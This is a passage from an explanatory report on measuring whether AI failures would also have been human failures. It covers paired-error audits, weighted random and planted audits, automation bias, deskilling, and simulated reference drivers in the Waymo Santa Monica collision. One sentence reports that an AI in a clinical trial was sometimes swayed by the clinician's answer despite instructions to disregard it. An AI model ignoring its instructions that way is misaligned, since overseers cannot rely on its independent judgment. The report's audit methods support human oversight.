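The paper illustrates the audit with invented figures for 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases, so the observed overlap is 2.1 times what would be expected. Even so, the clinician is right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model gets wrong. For a hospital that wants the model as a second check, the main concern is the 1.5% of cases in which neither would catch the error. If the hospital wants to replace the clinician with the model,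 the larger concern is the 6.0% that the clinician gets right and the model would get wrong.

Estimating the overlap precisely takes many cases. The paper suggests, for example, rejecting a model if the rate of shared errors exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval spans that limit. With the error rates above, 1,000 cases would contain only about seven shared errors if the errors were independent. A pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of that size, and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. For serious harm that occurs in about 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 would include about 10 examples, enough to notice a problem but too few to measure it. The researchers know of no hospital that has published such a table for a language model and unaided clinicians on the hospital's own cases.

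The company in the invented case kept a year of the engineer's verdicts, so it already has half of a paired record. It could run the automatic approver on the same commands and count how many fall in each cell. It would have to leave out the commands it used to train the approver, since the training data included the engineer's verdicts on those.

### When the human verdicts stop

Once the AI replaces the reviewer, the record gains no new human verdicts. The company can compare the approver with the engineer on last year's commands, but the invoices were deleted after the switch, so there is no human verdict on that command. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that evaluators can run an AI on cases that people decided in the past, but cannot find out afterward how a person would have decided a case under a different arrangement.

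*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, describes a closely related problem, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant, so the record contains no outcomes for people the judge detained. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes are visible, and the visible cases are not a random sample.

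Last year's commands have the same gap. Suppose the engineer judged 100,000 commands and refused 3,000, and the approver would have allowed 2,000 of those. None of the 2,000 ran, so anywhere from zero to all of them might have caused harm, and her refusals can't all be counted as catches. D'Amour, explaining a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that the uncertainty in comparing a human with an AI grows with the share of cases that the human refused and the AI would have accepted, which is 2% here. A randomised trial of two human arrangements can narrow the range, because each may let through some cases that the other would have stopped.

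An exact answer requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives one by assuming, among other things, that the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing. That assumption would fail if the engineer refused a command because she remembered a colleague's warning that wasn't in the log. The paper gives ranges for such cases. The company could also have someone inspect what each refused command would have deleted, if the data still exists.

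Mammography suffers less from this problem because a cancer usually comes to light eventually, whether or not the radiologist recalled the woman.

### Random audits and how to weight them

To keep collecting human verdicts after switching to AI, an organisation can send a random sample of cases to a reviewer who does not see the AI's decision. Christiano uses a biased coin to select cases this way for an AI that predicts its overseer's verdicts, and the method works equally well for an AI that does the task itself. If reviewers chose their own cases, they would favour those that looked suspicious, and the results would not represent the rest.

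The chance of an audit can differ between cases, as long as the organisation knows it and corrects for it. Each result counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated total = sum over audited cases of (result ÷ audit probability)

A case counts as an AI-only failure, scored 1, if the reviewer catches a real failure that the AI let through. Otherwise it scores 0. A failure found in a group with a 10% audit rate counts as ten, because on average nine similar failures went unaudited.

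In Bernstein and colleagues' data, the AI would have ruled out 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. Of these, 30 had scores of 0.05 or less and 111 had scores between 0.05 and 0.20. Suppose the centre adopted the AI, and radiologists read a random 10% of the mammograms in the lower group and 20% in the higher one. They would read about 12,900 mammograms and could expect to catch about 3 cancers in the lower group and 22 in the higher. Weighting these catches gives 3 × 10 + 22 × 5 = 140, close to the true total of 141. Scaling up the 25 catches without weights would give about 165, because the audit included a larger share of the higher-scoring mammograms.

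The estimate from a single audit would have a standard error of about 27 cancers. Reading the same number of mammograms, sampled at a uniform rate, would give a standard error of about 28, so sampling higher-scored mammograms at a higher rate improves precision very little here. It would help more if the AI's scores separated its failures from its successes more sharply.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refinement that also uses a prediction for every case, audited or not:

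estimated rate = average over all cases of [prediction + (*R* ÷ audit probability) × (human result − prediction)]

Here *R* is 1 if the case was in the audit and 0 if not. The formula uses the prediction for every case and, for audited cases, adds the prediction's error, weighted up to represent similar cases that nobody checked. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, and even bad ones do not bias it, provided the organisation fixes the audit probabilities in advance, draws cases independently and does not use a case's own audit result to make its prediction. Every case must also have some chance of selection. If the company never audited commands that the approver was confident about, no weighting could reveal the approver's confident mistakes.

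Audits designed to catch errors may be poorly suited to measuring them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses an AI's confidence to choose cases for review, aiming to limit the fraction of AI errors that escape audit while checking as few decisions as possible. Its formula counts an error as dealt with once it goes to an auditor, which assumes that auditors catch every error they review. An investigator of a shared failure cannot make that assumption.

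### How many audits a rare failure needs

A modest sample is enough to estimate how often common errors occur. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a human reviewer checked 1,000 of the 19,405 publications that an AI pipeline had labelled, without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. A sample of that size gives a percentage to within about three points, but it would be too small for rare errors. Among the mammograms that Mirai would have ruled out, only about one in 600 showed a cancer that radiologists had caught, so a random 1,000 would contain fewer than two on average.

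An organisation needs about 3*N* audits to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure that occurs once in *N* cases. For the ruled-out mammograms, that is about 1,800 audits. If one in 10,000 of the commands the approver allows is harmful and would have been refused by the engineer, the organisation needs about 30,000. The engineer would need 33 hours to judge that many commands at four seconds each, and would probably find only a few such failures. At Christiano's rate of one consultation in 100,000 decisions, the system would have to make three billion decisions to collect 30,000 verdicts.

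An audit also finds only the failures that the auditor catches. Shared failures get past the auditor too, so the company learns of them only if someone notices the harm later. To estimate the AI-only share, the company must also count the audited cases that the reviewer passed and that later went wrong. Suppose it audits a random 10% of commands, and the engineer catches 6 failures and passes 4 others that later cause visible harm. The estimate for all commands is 60 AI-only failures and 40 shared ones, so 60% are AI-only. If half of the shared failures are never noticed, the true number is about 80, and the AI-only share falls to 43%.

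## Planted tests and reviewers who work with AI

Random audits seldom include a rare failure, and blind reviewers usually know they are in a study. A planted test avoids both problems by hiding a known failure in a reviewer's ordinary work, where the reviewer takes it for a real case, and recording whether the reviewer stops it. The share of planted failures that reviewers stop estimates the probability of catching that kind of failure under normal workload and time pressure. Gordon and colleagues' pilot used this method with 21 interval cancers but was too small to give a reliable rate.

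### Fifty cancers hidden in routine screening

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran a larger test. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the screening work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. Each film carried an invented name and identification number, and only one radiologist read it. Radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted film then learned that it was a test. None reported noticing that a planted film was out of place.

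Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 films in a laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers on average. In routine work, the radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers (15 of 50, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 44%).

The laboratory session resembles a blind re-review in which failures are common, and its results show how such a review can mislead. All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that routine screening had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. An investigator who showed one of those seven films to this panel would have concluded that practically any radiologist would catch the cancer, yet a radiologist at the same hospital had missed it. Six catches out of six are compatible with a catch probability as low as about 61%, so one such miss would not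 be surprising, but seven among 50 cancers are harder to attribute to chance.

### Why rare failures are easier to miss

Cancer appeared on half the films in the laboratory but on only about 1% in the clinic, and Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to this difference. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), even with unlimited time to look. They demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, and they stop searching sooner. This is usually sensible, since an ambiguous shape is more likely to be harmless when nearly everything is, and it tends to reduce false alarms. The radiologists flagged 20% of the planted normal films in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although chance could explain that difference.

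A stricter threshold probably does not account for the whole gap. The standard model of signal detection treats each verdict as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a threshold. In that model, relaxing the threshold enough to raise false alarms from 20% to 27% would cut misses from 30% to about 23%, but the radiologists missed only 12%. The two settings also differed in other ways, and a perfect comparison is impossible because radiologists would notice if half the patients in a clinic had cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation, at least, should have favoured the clinic, where the radiologists believed real patients depended on them.

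The engineer in the invented case might see one harmful command among thousands, so the prevalence effect could lower her catch rate too. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones. Either the prevalence effect or fatigue would explain that.

### The laboratory effect

For *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms in a laboratory. The radiologists had read some of these mammograms before in the clinic, and the others were new to them. On average, they had read the same mammograms significantly more accurately in the clinic, and they had differed less from one another there.

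Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the reverse. Ten expert readers in Australia each re-read 200 of their own past cases, and their overall scores tended to be higher under test conditions than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in two earlier studies did better in the clinic because they had computer-aided diagnosis or additional images there. Their own comparison has a different weakness, because they designed each set to include ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. That would fix the clinical catch rate at 50%, and a reader who normally catches most cancers would tend to beat 50% on any second reading, even in the clinic.

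Investigators therefore can't assume that people always catch more failures in a study than at work. Frequent failures and extra alertness can raise a blind panel's catch rate above the everyday rate, while missing information and the lack of real consequences can lower it. Because a panel can do worse than people at work, if it misses a failure, that is weaker evidence that the original reviewer would have missed it too.

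### Planted weapons and mock casework

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use planted films as a routine quality check. Airports already do something similar, called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is suspicious, and a message then reveals that the threat was fictional. Over time, each screener builds a record of hits and misses on threats known to be in the image.

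Forensic laboratories can use blind proficiency tests. Quality staff prepare mock evidence with a known answer, such as a print from a known finger, and submit it through the usual channels so that the examiner thinks it is real casework. In a declared test, the examiner knows it is a test. A blind test can also catch errors in the steps around the examiner's judgment, such as handling the evidence and writing the report.

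Both methods work only if reviewers can't tell that an item is a test. A screener may recognise a projected pistol as a test because they have seen the same image several times or because it looks pasted into the bag. A forensic examiner may become suspicious because a package is so tidy or because nobody has heard of the detective. Suppose reviewers recognise 20 of 100 planted items as tests and stop all of them, then stop 40 of the other 80. They score 60%, but they caught only half of the items they didn't recognise as tests. An organisation can ask reviewers to report suspected tests and count those separately, but the rate for the remaining items may be too low, because the most careful reviewers are likely to notice both the danger and the signs of a test.

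A company could plant commands in its engineers' sessions during real work, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The software would show each planted command and record the engineer's verdict, but never run the command. If one command in every 1,000 were planted, an engineer who judged 100,000 a year would see 50 in six months, enough to estimate her catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. Estimating it from real failures alone could take decades if only one command in 10,000 is a failure and most failures go unnoticed.

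The planted commands would have to resemble the failure under investigation. Anthropic's were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting "billing-test-old" looked like exactly what the engineer had asked for, so people would probably refuse it less often. Planted commands would also have to be rare. The planted cancers in Evans and colleagues' test raised the share of films with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so they outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one. Evans and colleagues consider that change too small to have affected the radiologists. If a company planted one harmful command in every twenty, it would lose much of the rarity it wanted to reproduce.

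### When the AI's advice is wrong

Many reviewers now see an AI's verdict before they give their own, and they may adopt its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers can measure this bias by planting errors in the AI's output.

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in AI-written medical advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult the original recommendations, and the other half could consult a version with errors planted in three of the six.

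Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. They put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm on those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or roughly 28 and 37 points. If the two sets of cases were also equally hard, physicians still put the correct diagnosis first about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. That is only a rough estimate of how often they caught bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses probably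 came from people who never read the bad advice.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so the losses of 14 and 18 points do not measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that every participant had the same training, so the trial cannot show whether training helps.

Sánchez also reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one, but the experiment shows that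 experience only partly protects radiologists from bad advice.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes offers the most useful comparison for an investigator. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without an AI's prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median catch rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Most of the AI's misses were therefore AI-only failures when compared with readers working in place of the AI, but shared failures when compared with readers working with it, who could see that it had marked nothing.

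The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the same people read the same cases both ways, so differences between readers or between cancers are unlikely to explain the 32-point drop.

### Who answers first

Having the reviewer answer first might protect against the AI's influence. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared answering before and after seeing the AI's analysis, with 70 American clinicians and up to six written cases each. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% with conventional resources, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis and revising their answers.

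The 3-point difference between the two final scores could be due to chance, since the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Clinicians who saw the AI's advice first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. The AI alone averaged 87%, so relying on its advice usually helped. These averages cannot show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

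Answering first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before the AI could influence them. An investigator can then see whether someone caught a problem but dropped the concern after reading the AI's opinion. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%. Without the first answers, an investigator couldn't distinguish those declines from ordinary mistakes.

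Everett and colleagues report that when the AI answered after the clinician, the clinician's answer sometimes influenced it, even though it had been told to disregard that answer.

### Correct warnings that people dismissed

People can also reject correct advice from an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The second readers saw the first reader's marks and could confirm them, dismiss them or add their own. For half the cases, they also knew whether the first reader was an AI or a human.

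Across 1,760 double readings, the second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked and none that a human first reader had correctly marked. First readers, human and AI together, correctly marked cancers 316 times. The AI went first in about half the readings, so the second readers dismissed roughly 8% of its correct marks.

Radiologists made seven of the dismissals when they knew that the marks came from an AI and six when they did not, so open distrust of AI does not explain them. False alarms might explain them, because the AI correctly cleared only 71.5% of the breasts without cancer, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. Radiologists who had just dismissed several false marks may have been too quick to dismiss a correct one.

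Such a case is a human-only error, because the AI caught the cancer and a human let it through. An investigator who starts from the harm could easily blame the AI instead. More human review of the same kind would not have helped, although fewer false alarms might have.

The radiologists' scepticism also had benefits. When AI and human first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading, mainly because the radiologists corrected many of the AI's false alarms. They were less successful at finding missed cancers. The first reader, AI or human, missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them (38%). The rate was similar (39%) in the eye-tracking study, where the AI had also left the cancer unmarked. Cancers were far more common in both studies than in ordinary screening, so the prevalence effect could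 make the rate even lower in everyday practice.

### Skill after months with AI

Working with AI may change how people perform even when it is switched off. The main evidence is a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Sánchez reviews. The centres introduced an AI that points out polyps during colonoscopy but did not use it in every procedure. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

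If the patients in the two periods were comparable, the endoscopists were now missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would earlier have found one. But the study was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed. Any detection rate leaves this doubt because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma, whereas in a planted test the number of failures is known from the start.

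*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no overall loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies. They found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of procedures before they had the AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after the researchers removed it. The seven less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with the AI, but the six experienced ones did not.

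The difference in timing may explain the conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, because it did not improve their results. Finally, this measure would miss a loss of skill that affected only polyps smaller than 5 mm.

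An average can also stay the same while individuals change. From the beginning to the end, detection rates fell for three of the six experienced Norwegians, in one case from 36.1% to 28.5%, and rose for the other three. Some of this is surely chance, but an investigator interested in a particular engineer should not assume that she matches the average.

### Which reviewer to test

The company in the invented case may want to know what would have happened if it had never introduced the automatic approver. The right reviewer to test is then an engineer who still approves commands by hand every day without seeing an AI verdict, so the closest test would be to give planted commands to engineers on teams without an approver. Testing the original engineer now could underestimate the catch rate, because she may be out of practice.

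The test should include that same lack of practice if the company is deciding whether to switch the approver off, because the company then needs to know how its present engineers would do without the AI right away. It should test them in the first weeks and again some months later, since the Norwegian results don't rule out that skill fades and then returns. If the approver handles only some commands and engineers still judge the rest, the engineers are in the same position as the Polish endoscopists, and the company should test them on the commands they judge alone.

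If a company plans to have an engineer review commands after the approver, it has to test someone who sees the approver's verdict. The planted commands should be harmful ones marked as approved, because those are the failures the engineer would have to catch. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* likewise advises hospitals to repeat their paired-error audit with clinicians who use the model.

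## Simulated humans in reconstructed accidents

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

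The 14 mph comes from a computer model. A company can test an engineer by planting a harmful command in their session, but nobody can test ordinary drivers by sending a child running in front of them. Road safety researchers instead build a reference human, a mathematical model of how a person would have acted, and run it in a reconstruction of the event. The result depends heavily on where the reconstruction begins and what kind of driver the model represents, even though it looks precise.

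### How a reference driver works

Waymo's post does not name the model or give its inputs. The company's published reference driver is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a sober, alert driver who is already looking towards the danger. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains how to time its response. A simulation of this kind has six steps.

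1. Reconstruct the positions and speeds of everyone involved from video and sensor data.
2. Remove whatever the real driver or automated system did to avoid the crash, so that the car carries on as before.
3. Mark the moment when the first surprising evidence of danger appears, and the moment when the danger has become clear.
4. Calculate a response time from the gap between those two moments.
5. Once that time has passed, apply the brakes or turn the wheel.
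6. See whether there is still a collision and, if so, at what speed.

The third step departs from older methods, which start the clock at a visible event such as a brake light and allow a fixed time for the response, often 1.25 seconds. Engström and colleagues object that the same brake light can mean different things. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake and has no emergency to respond to. They therefore start the clock when events first contradict what the driver expected. The time from then until the danger is clear is the ramp-up time, and the formula is:

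response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the danger is clear at once, the driver responds in 0.63 seconds. Each second the danger takes to build up adds about half a second to the response time. These numbers come from a fit to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. Build-up time had a correlation of 0.55 with response time, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in response time between drivers and events.

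They then compared the formula with average response times in four driving-simulator experiments. Where the danger developed fastest, drivers took 1.04 seconds and the formula gave 0.94. Where it developed slowest, drivers took 3.16 seconds and the formula gave only 2.36. A fixed 1.25 seconds would have been less accurate in all four experiments. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) also argues against general reaction times, because drivers in head-on emergencies tend to wait before acting, depending on how much time is left and how uncertain the situation is.

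For the fifth step, Waymo runs NIEON three times, once braking, once swerving left and once swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that a real driver would have to choose one, and that no real population of drivers performs at NIEON's level, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. NIEON is a demanding benchmark in those respects, but its response time is roughly the average for attentive drivers, so many of them would respond sooner.

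### What 0.3 seconds can do

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the response time. Suppose the Waymo car was 8 metres from the girl's path when she came into view, and that it took half a second to become clear that she would not stop. The formula gives a response time of 0.63 + 0.47 × 0.5, or about 0.87 seconds. At 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), the car covers 6.6 metres in that time and has 1.4 metres left in which to brake. If it slows at a constant 7 metres per second squared, then:

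impact speed = √(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*))

Here *v* is the starting speed, *a* the braking rate, *d* the distance and *t* the response time. The result is about 14 mph. The 8 metres is invented to match Waymo's result. The calculation also ignores the moment real brakes take to reach full force.

| Response time | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | No impact |
| 0.6 seconds | 7 mph |
| 0.7 seconds | 10 mph |
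| 0.87 seconds | 14 mph |
| 1.0 seconds | 16 mph |
| 1.1 seconds or more | 17 mph, with no time to brake |

Braking just over half a second later can turn a complete stop into a collision at full speed. At the same braking rate, a delay of about 0.3 seconds accounts for the difference between hitting the girl at 6 mph and at 14 mph, whatever the distance.

That is a small margin for a method that relies on people marking moments in a video. In Engström and colleagues' study, two annotators marked each event and discussed only disagreements of 0.3 seconds or more. If both marks in the example were wrong by 0.3 seconds, the impact speed could be from just under 6 mph to 17 mph. Waymo's sensors probably allow more precise marking than the old video in that study, but the company has not published a margin of error for the 14 mph figure.

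A single response time also gives only a single impact speed, but an investigator needs a catch probability, which here is the share of comparable drivers who would have stopped in time. To estimate it, the investigator would have to run the simulation many times with response times drawn from a realistic range. In the example, a driver must respond within about 0.51 seconds to avoid hitting the girl. If response times followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.87 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, about 4% of attentive drivers would respond in time. With a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, about 12% would. Including drivers who were looking away, as the Uber test driver in Tempe was, would lower both percentages.

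### The speed before the child appeared

Waymo's comparison with a human "in this same situation" implies that the simulated driver was also going 17 mph at the same spot. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, disputes that starting point in Axios' *Robot vs. human*. He argues that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off earlier, or taken another route, and so not needed a panic stop. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

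In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal collisions. NIEON removed 84% of the risk of serious injury and Waymo's system removed 93%. These figures cover only the response to a conflict, which the researchers distinguish from staying out of one. Engström and colleagues, also at Waymo, concede that their formula cannot represent a driver who slows down, or moves a foot to the brake, because of earlier warning signs. A simulation that starts at 17 mph therefore cannot include the driver Koopman has in mind.

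The effect of the starting speed is easy to see if the rest of the example stays the same, including the 0.87-second response time.

| Speed when the girl appears | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph, with no time to brake |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | About 8.5 mph |
| 13 mph | No impact |

An ordinary attentive driver going 13 mph would have stopped about half a metre short of the girl without reacting any faster than NIEON, but at 25 mph would have hit her at full speed. The table does not account for the fact that a slower or faster car would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

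The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the site was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto the street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it.

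At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the Waymo car was probably over the speed limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB has not said how fast the car was going inside the 15 mph zone. Newton also says the NTSB concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, but the preliminary account contains no such conclusion.

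The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own investigation on 28 January. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car exercised "appropriate caution". Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

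The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the company should release one, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has footage from the car and a school camera, so it can check the reconstruction and look for earlier warning signs.

Waymo's claim is plausible as a statement about braking, but it does not answer NHTSA's question about caution. Investigators could get closer to an answer by measuring how fast people drive on that street during school drop-off, then running the simulation from each of those speeds. If most drivers slow to 13 mph, the collision looks like an AI-only failure, and the remedy is to make the car slow down too. If most drive at 17 mph or more, it looks like a shared failure, and a lower speed limit might help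 more than a human driver would.

### Two drivers in a UN regulation

UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of systems that keep a car in its lane on highways, includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes a person could have prevented. The models cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes both models and tests them on cut-ins.

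One model uses a fixed delay. The other uses fuzzy logic, which treats risk as a matter of degree rather than as a threshold.

| | NIEON | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to respond when | Events first contradict the driver's expectations | The other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane | The predicted paths of the two cars suggest a risk |
| Timing | 0.63 seconds plus 0.47 × ramp-up time | 1.15 seconds, then brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away | Brakes as risk develops |
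| Action | Best result of braking, swerving left and swerving right | Brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared | Brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution, or 6 if a crash is imminent |

The regulation does not cover children running into a street, but its fixed delay shows how much the result can depend on the choice of model. In the Santa Monica example, a driver who took 1.15 seconds to respond would have hit the girl at 17 mph.

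Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from the same American driving study that supplied the data for NIEON. In each one, a driver had braked to avoid a car that cut in. They removed the braking, held the car's speed constant and let each model control it, while the other car followed its recorded path. Without any reaction from the driver, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

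The fixed-delay model reacted in 34 of the 38 events. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of those 34, and its median lag behind the real driver across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, which does not affect the model's fixed delay. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

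These errors would mislead an investigator in opposite directions. If an automated car crashed in one of the three events where the fixed-delay model did, an investigator using that model would class the crash as unpreventable, and therefore as a shared failure, although a real driver had avoided a crash in the same event. The fuzzy model might brake for a slight drift that a careful person would ignore. If the other car then swerved across suddenly, the model would already have slowed enough to avoid it, and the investigator would class the crash as AI-only although no ordinary driver could have prevented it.

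The sample contains only events in which the driver avoided a crash, which makes the human drivers look better. That probably explains little of the difference between them and the model, because only three of the 685 cut-ins the researchers started with were crashes. A larger concern is that most events entered the database because someone braked or swerved hard, so drivers who noticed a cut-in early and slowed gently are mostly missing. Two thirds of the drivers were also under 35. Olleja and colleagues think the sample was no safer than average, and perhaps less safe, so a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than these people, not later.

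A newer model is meant to reproduce the driver's whole response, not only its timing. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) simulate a driver who keeps predicting what other cars will do and makes a new plan once enough surprising evidence has built up. They fitted the model by hand to two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third without changing its settings. It closely matched how people braked and swerved. But all three conflicts were between cars, as were all the tests of NIEON's timing described above, so a good match is only indirect evidence about how a driver would respond to a child stepping out from a line of traffic.

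### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard in words instead of equations. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, argue that virtual tests focus too much on collisions to measure whether a car drives carefully and competently. A car that parks across two spaces, for example, has parked incompetently even though it hit nothing. Drawing on the British Highway Code and European rules, they list ten characteristics of a careful and competent driver, including anticipation, caution, patience and responsiveness. They have not yet set the thresholds a car would have to meet.

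Under that standard, an investigator of the Santa Monica collision would have to decide how fast a careful and competent driver would have gone past the school. Traffic data can help, but the answer is partly a judgment about how people ought to drive. If most drivers pass the school too fast, the investigator could correctly find that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the collision and that most real drivers would not have.

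### The pilots who turned back at once

A simulated person can also have an unfair advantage. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Investigators still wanted to know whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

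The NTSB's 2010 accident report describes trials in an Airbus simulator. The pilots knew about the manoeuvre in advance and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines lost thrust. They landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs. The landing failed in one run where the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and choose what to do.

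One run is too few to estimate a success rate, but delay clearly lowers the chance of success, because an aircraft without thrust loses height every second. The immediate turns tested what the aircraft could do when the pilot had already decided to turn. The NTSB noted that they left out the time a real crew would need before turning, and concluded that landing on the river had offered the best chance of survival.

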